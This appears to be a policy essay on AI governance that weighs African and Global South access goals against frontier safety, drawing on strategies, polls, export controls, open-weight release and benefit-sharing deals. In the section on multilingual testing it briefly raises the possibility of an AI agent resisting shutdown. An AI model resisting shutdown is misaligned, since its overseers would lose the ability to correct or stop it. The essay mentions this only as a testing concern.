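In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) compared African governments' public statements with the national strategies that officials write to guide policy. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They graded each country by hand.

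Every strategy scored high for its emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more. Morocco and Nigeria scored high, while Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia scored low. For the nine countries with grades for both kinds of document, the two often differ:

| Country | Attention to safety in strategy | Attention to safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
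| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

In four of the nine countries, leaders and ministers gave safety less attention in public than their strategies did. South Africa is the only country where they gave it more. Someone who judged these governments by their speeches alone would tend to underestimate their interest in safety. Relying on the strategies alone could lead to the opposite error. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain ambitions that a government lacks the capacity to carry out.

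The strategies deal mostly with disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, so a high score for safety does not mean that a government is worried about catastrophe. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks, and Kenya's discusses data colonialism and the power of technology platforms. But Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to increasingly capable frontier systems, the concentration of AI-enabled power or the erosion of democracy.

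The African Union uses "risk" more broadly than the frontier-safety camp does. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) explains that the Union's 2024 strategy covers environmental harm, faults such as bias, structural risks and threats to African values. The structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. On this view the divide is itself one of the dangers of AI, so it is hard to treat "inclusion" and "safety" as alternatives.

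One explanation for the pattern is that governments short of money for hospitals and electricity treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa. Their reply is good for those harms but weaker for loss of control, which they describe as a longer-term risk. They also argue that governments that wait may have to follow rules that others wrote. Only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes.

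The study's sample is too small to represent Africa, let alone the South. It includes only statements in which AI was a central subject, and it leaves out some material because of its language. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the more active governments. Another reader might also grade the same documents differently. The results show that these governments put development first, but not that they do so more than governments in Europe or North America, because the study did not grade any Northern strategies. The study also acknowledges that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance.

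### What the public wants

Opinion polls come closer to comparing North and South. In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in eight advanced and seven emerging economies (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*, GZERO Media). Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Common fears included job losses, misuse and the loss of human control over advanced systems.

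The pollsters also asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians gave the most negative answers on balance, followed by people in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. This fits the usual picture of a hopeful South and an anxious North, though people can be hopeful about AI's overall effect and still want strict rules.

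Other surveys support the distinction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results of an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in spring 2025. Across all countries, 59 per cent agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 per cent agreed that the products make them nervous, so some people must have agreed with both. In India, the share who were nervous rose by 14 percentage points in a year, the largest rise of any country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by only two.

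In a survey by Ipsos and Google, people in 21 countries had to choose whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to use regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Overall, 58 per cent chose innovation and 41 per cent chose regulation. Developing countries were at both ends of the range. Nigeria had the largest share for innovation, at 71 per cent, while majorities in India (54 per cent) and South Africa (53 per cent) chose regulation. In the United States, 53 per cent chose innovation.

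The wording of these questions limits what we can conclude from the answers. Protecting an industry from disruption is a different aim from preventing an engineered pandemic, and the mention of science and medicine makes the other option sound attractive. None of the questions offered a choice between closing the AI divide and preventing a catastrophe.

A third survey focused on young people in poorer countries. In 2026, the charity Restless Development and academics at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in eight African countries, India and Nepal, with the United Kingdom for comparison. They described the results in the South African technology magazine Stuff. More than seven in ten respondents in the poorer countries expected AI to improve education, and many wanted tools that work in their own languages and cheaper data. In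 every African country except Nigeria, more than half said that high data costs limited their use of AI.

These respondents also had worries, and frequent users of AI tended to worry more. Daily users were most concerned about who owns their data and about the power of AI companies. Most respondents saw AI safety as a matter of governance more than of technology, and they overwhelmingly wanted governments, not companies, to set the rules. Young people who want access to AI often want it regulated as well.

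But two-thirds of the respondents used AI every day, while Microsoft estimates that only about one in six working-age people in the South uses it at all. The sample is more connected than the general population and averages fewer than 200 people per country. Larger surveys can have a similar problem. Stanford HAI notes that in an online study of 48,340 people in 47 countries, the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. Online polls miss people without internet access, who have the most direct experience of the divide.

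### Where governments and their publics differ

In Nigeria, the vice-president's confident speech matches public opinion well, but his government's strategy scored high on safety. According to Okolo and Raji, Nigeria's House of Representatives also gave four AI bills a second reading in December 2024, including one that provides for risk assessment and penalties. The remark about paranoia therefore poorly represents Nigerian policy as a whole.

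India's foreign minister stressed the country's freedom to build its own models, but the Indian public leans towards regulation. Indians have become more nervous about AI, though they are also among the most positive about its effect on society. In South Africa, by contrast, the public prefers regulation and the president signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, in line with that preference.

The gap between government and public is widest in the United States. The US government rejects global governance of AI, but Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the polls about AI, and only 31 per cent trust their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share in any country Ipsos surveyed. In another survey, 41 per cent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 per cent thought it would go too far. This is some evidence of a demand for safety in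 the North, but the question was about national law, and many of these Americans may share their government's opposition to a global regulator. People do not have much trust in foreign governments to regulate AI either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

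## Whether the two agendas conflict or can be combined

Many governments ask for both access to AI and control over it. These aims conflict most over who may build and download advanced systems, and much less over diplomatic time and money. Some measures, such as testing models in more languages, serve both.

### Limits on chips and pace

Pacing means deliberately slowing or staging the development of frontier AI. Countries without frontier developers may suspect that those in the lead want to stop others from catching up. This was the worry behind Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised the risks of both cyberattacks and exclusion, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

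Recent American policy gives this worry some basis. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy with few limits, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most of the rest faced caps. The middle group included India and Kenya but also Switzerland and Poland, so the groups did not fully match the North–South divide. The rule also set conditions on exporting the weights, or trained parameters, of advanced models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, days before companies had to comply, and said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

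The rule put no limit on what American companies could train at home. An export control like this holds back developers who are already behind, whereas pacing slows the leaders first and gives others time to catch up. One fair test of a limit is therefore whether it binds the leading developers at least as tightly as everyone else.

A limit can pass this test at first and fail it later. Most proposals for a safety treaty would regulate models that take more than a set number of calculations to train. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. A high threshold affects only a few companies. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so regulators would have to lower the threshold over time, and it could eventually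 catch smaller developers in poorer countries.

Scholefield and colleagues would also let a network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable, but every institute they listed was in a rich country. Pakistan's objection would apply to such a network unless developing countries had a real part in running it.

Export controls can also make safety agreements harder to reach. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that they make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Most of its contributors are Chinese, and China is the main target of the controls, but the argument is plausible because a government that can't buy chips has less reason to help police their use.

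### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A government that uses one can keep sensitive data in the country, and the developer cannot revoke its access. But users can also retrain the model to weaken or remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares four kinds of release:

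| Kind of release | Control that outsiders gain | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary: developer keeps the weights | None | The most possible, but still insufficient |
| Open-weight | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source: weights plus some materials for reproducing them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development: outsiders join the whole process (rare) | Maximum | Almost none |

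By this comparison, developers lose almost all their control over misuse when they release the weights. Publishing the training data as well gives other countries more independence, with little further loss of control.

Open weights bring the South risks as well as benefits. The Scientific Panel considers the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer means of limiting the damage.

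The two agendas conflict mainly over the most capable models, since a clinic or a farm adviser rarely needs a model with dangerous abilities. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that specialised tools for health, farming and public services raise fewer security concerns than general-purpose models. For the most capable models, it suggests "structured access", in which people use a model through the developer's servers and within set limits. This keeps the safeguards in place but also lets the developer cut a country off. No form of release offers both full independence and reliable safeguards, so the conflict will grow as open-weight models gain more dangerous abilities. Releasing a model that proves dangerous would also be hard to undo, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

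### Diplomatic time and money

AI diplomacy takes up a lot of officials' time. Over about six weeks in summer 2026, governments could attend a G7 summit in France, the Global Dialogue and two other UN meetings in Geneva, a US-led summit in Washington, and China's AI conference in Shanghai. A small foreign ministry can't follow all of these closely.

Governments and other participants also disagree about how to use the Global Dialogue's time. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The organisers avoided choosing by giving the AI divide and safety a session each. Giving both enough time is harder when negotiators have to settle details, because the Dialogue lasts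 only two days a year.

The two agendas compete less for money. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres suggested starting a Global Fund for AI with $1 billion to $3 billion. Even $3 billion is about 0.4 per cent of what the biggest American technology companies are expected to invest in 2026. Donors could pay it without cutting any safety budget. They are more likely to take it from other aid, which is already short. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

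### Whether a few countries could act alone

Frontier AI is concentrated in so few countries that their governments could do much to restrain it without the rest of the world. The United States mainly needed help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to enforce its chip controls against China. By contrast, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

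This weakens the claim that states must close the divide before they can address frontier risk. The US or Chinese government could act alone to stop a particular company from training a particular model next year, which a forum of 193 states could not do.

A small group would find it harder to keep control for long, because frontier capabilities spread as they become cheaper, and they spread faster if developers release the weights. Dennis and colleagues also expect that some states with less advanced AI sectors would evade an agreement, or refuse to join, if they thought it would hold back their own industries. The small group could therefore gain time, but would eventually need the cooperation of countries that had no say in its rules.

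### Testing that serves both aims

The two agendas overlap most in testing AI systems. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. The paper proposes an African institute, a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

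Tests in local languages matter because, as the Scientific Panel found, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of harm, such as an East African scam that involves a mobile money service and a message in a local language. Segun and colleagues describe a case of misuse in Ghana, where a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments in an attempt to influence the presidential election, until OpenAI banned its accounts.

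The language gap endangers rich countries too. Someone in Paris or Chicago could use a translation tool to put a dangerous request into a language in which a model's safeguards are weak. An evaluator in Nigeria who finds such a weakness in Hausa therefore protects people in other countries too.

But testing of this kind covers only part of each agenda. It doesn't provide a country with chips, and a test in Hausa provides little evidence about whether an AI agent would resist being shut down. Evaluators need access to the models, which companies can refuse. Even with access, they can't prove that a system is safe, as Britain's AI institute has acknowledged. Segun and colleagues define AI safety broadly, to include job losses, surveillance and environmental costs, so an African institute might spend only some of its time on catastrophic risk.

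Governments can start work on testing without settling their larger disagreements. At the Global Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested that willing countries agree on a minimum set of compatible practices by 2027. Chatham House thinks these could include shared terms, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages, all of which are technical enough for cooperation to continue despite geopolitical tension.

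### Access in return for safeguards

A more ambitious idea is to offer countries access to AI in exchange for safety commitments. Under benefit-sharing, states or companies that lead in AI give others access to models, compute, money or know-how. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described an early version, an international body called the "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. Dennis and colleagues discuss giving such access only to countries that participate in safety agreements.

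The usual model is nuclear energy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. Many non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments. Dennis and colleagues accept that the treaty's restrictions were meant to improve global security, but say they also created lasting inequalities, which have become more contentious over time.

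AI leaders may have less to offer than nuclear suppliers did. A reactor needs fuel and equipment that few countries can make, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes between benefits that spread passively through markets and benefits shared on purpose. Countries will give up less for a formal deal the more they can get through the market.

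For example, suppose a state joins a deal only if the value of access, minus the burden of the safeguards, is greater than the value of its best alternative. If, to use invented numbers, access is worth 10, the burden is 3 and the best alternative is worth 5, the state joins because the deal is worth 7 to it. If free models raise the value of the alternative to 8, it stays out. To bring it back, the leaders would have to offer access worth more than 11 or reduce the burden to less than 2.

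The state's decision also depends on trust. Suppose the alternative is still worth 5, but the leaders might break their promise after the state has adopted the safeguards and given up the alternative. The state should then join only if it thinks the chance of receiving the promised access is above 80 per cent, since 80 per cent of 10, minus 3, is 5. States that feel cheated by the nuclear bargain may not be that confident.

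The leaders could offer some things that free models do not replace. Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most of the world could already use free models close to the frontier, but people still need compute to run them. At the time, moderate monthly use of a leading commercial model cost about 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, so these figures are probably out of date, but cheap compute would still be valuable to many countries. So would access to the most powerful models, which the Scientific Panel expects governments to restrict for national security reasons.

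The leaders could also abuse the bargain. They could impose new export controls and then offer to relax them in return for concessions, making countries give something up for access they would otherwise have had. Dennis and colleagues warn of this tactic, and they also warn that a country that comes to depend on foreign AI could later face threats to withdraw it. A bargain abused in these ways would make the gatekeeping problem worse.

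### Rival offers from China and the United States

China and the United States already offer other countries cooperation on AI outside any universal agreement. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026, South China Morning Post) describes China's wider offer to the Global South as a package of training and infrastructure, combined with a bid for more influence over global governance. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the summit that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". He wanted countries to be able to seize AI's opportunities first.

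The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. According to Tanner and colleagues, its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama. Its fund plans three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. For now, Pax Silica offers its signatories a place in the supply chain more than access to AI.

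Each bloc offers governments an alternative to a universal deal and to the other bloc. A government that can get data centres and training from China without strict safeguards has less reason to accept such safeguards in return for access through the UN. This competition may help narrow the divide, because countries can hold out for better terms, but it also makes it harder for anyone to insist on safeguards.

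Both alternatives have drawbacks, however. A country that joins a bloc may come to depend on one supplier or face pressure to take sides. Members can still support safety measures, as Kazakhstan did when it joined Pax Silica and also signed the Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. China included security governance in the AI cooperation plan it published in Shanghai.

If both blocs required the same basic tests, a country could not avoid them by switching blocs. The United States and China would first have to agree on the tests.

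### Separate tracks

The two agendas could also proceed separately. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as proceeding on three levels in the autumn of 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the universal talks at the UN. It suggests these efforts might eventually converge at the UN.

A narrow deal is easier to reach because two rivals can discuss accidents without agreeing on how the world should govern AI. It also avoids the global governance that the United States objects to, and it includes the two countries with most of the world's AI compute. Developing countries could get help with skills or infrastructure without waiting for the two powers to settle their differences.

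But AI incidents can harm people in other countries. After a breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, a channel between Washington and Beijing would help Australia only if one of them passed the warning on. The compatible incident reports that Chatham House describes could help connect the tracks.

Separating the two agendas would also take some bargaining power away from developing countries. In a single negotiation, they can refuse to support safety rules until they get something in return, but on a separate track they would depend on donors' goodwill. The UN track may also not last, since the Global Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting.

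### Who would pay

The Global Fund for AI is the clearest test of whether the help would arrive. The United Nations sorts countries into five levels of AI capacity, from having almost none to developing leading models. The fund would spend its first $1 billion to $3 billion over two to four years, mainly on moving a group of countries from the lowest level to the next. Countries at that level typically have a national strategy, some basic compute in universities or government institutions, and a small but growing number of specialists.

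This is a modest goal. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked, or are small islands. If the fund divided the money equally among them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million, less than half of what the company described by the Advisory Body spent on a single training run. That could pay for a team of evaluators and some rented compute, which fits the plan for shared testing, but it would not enable any country to compete with the frontier developers.

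Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and in July 2026 the Scientific Panel still called it a proposal. Larger sums have often been announced, such as the $60 billion African fund that a 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create. But the United Nations found that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. It also found that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

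Voluntary funding is a particular problem for a bargain that trades access for safeguards, because donors can stop paying after recipients have changed their laws. The UN report describes one remedy from global health. Donor governments made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years to Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the World Bank sold bonds against those pledges to raise the money immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. A similar arrangement for AI would give recipients a firmer promise, but donors would have to be willing to make such long commitments.

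The arrangement between the United States and China on incidents does not need such a fund. If the two agendas were pursued separately, the safety work could go ahead while poorer countries were still waiting for the money.
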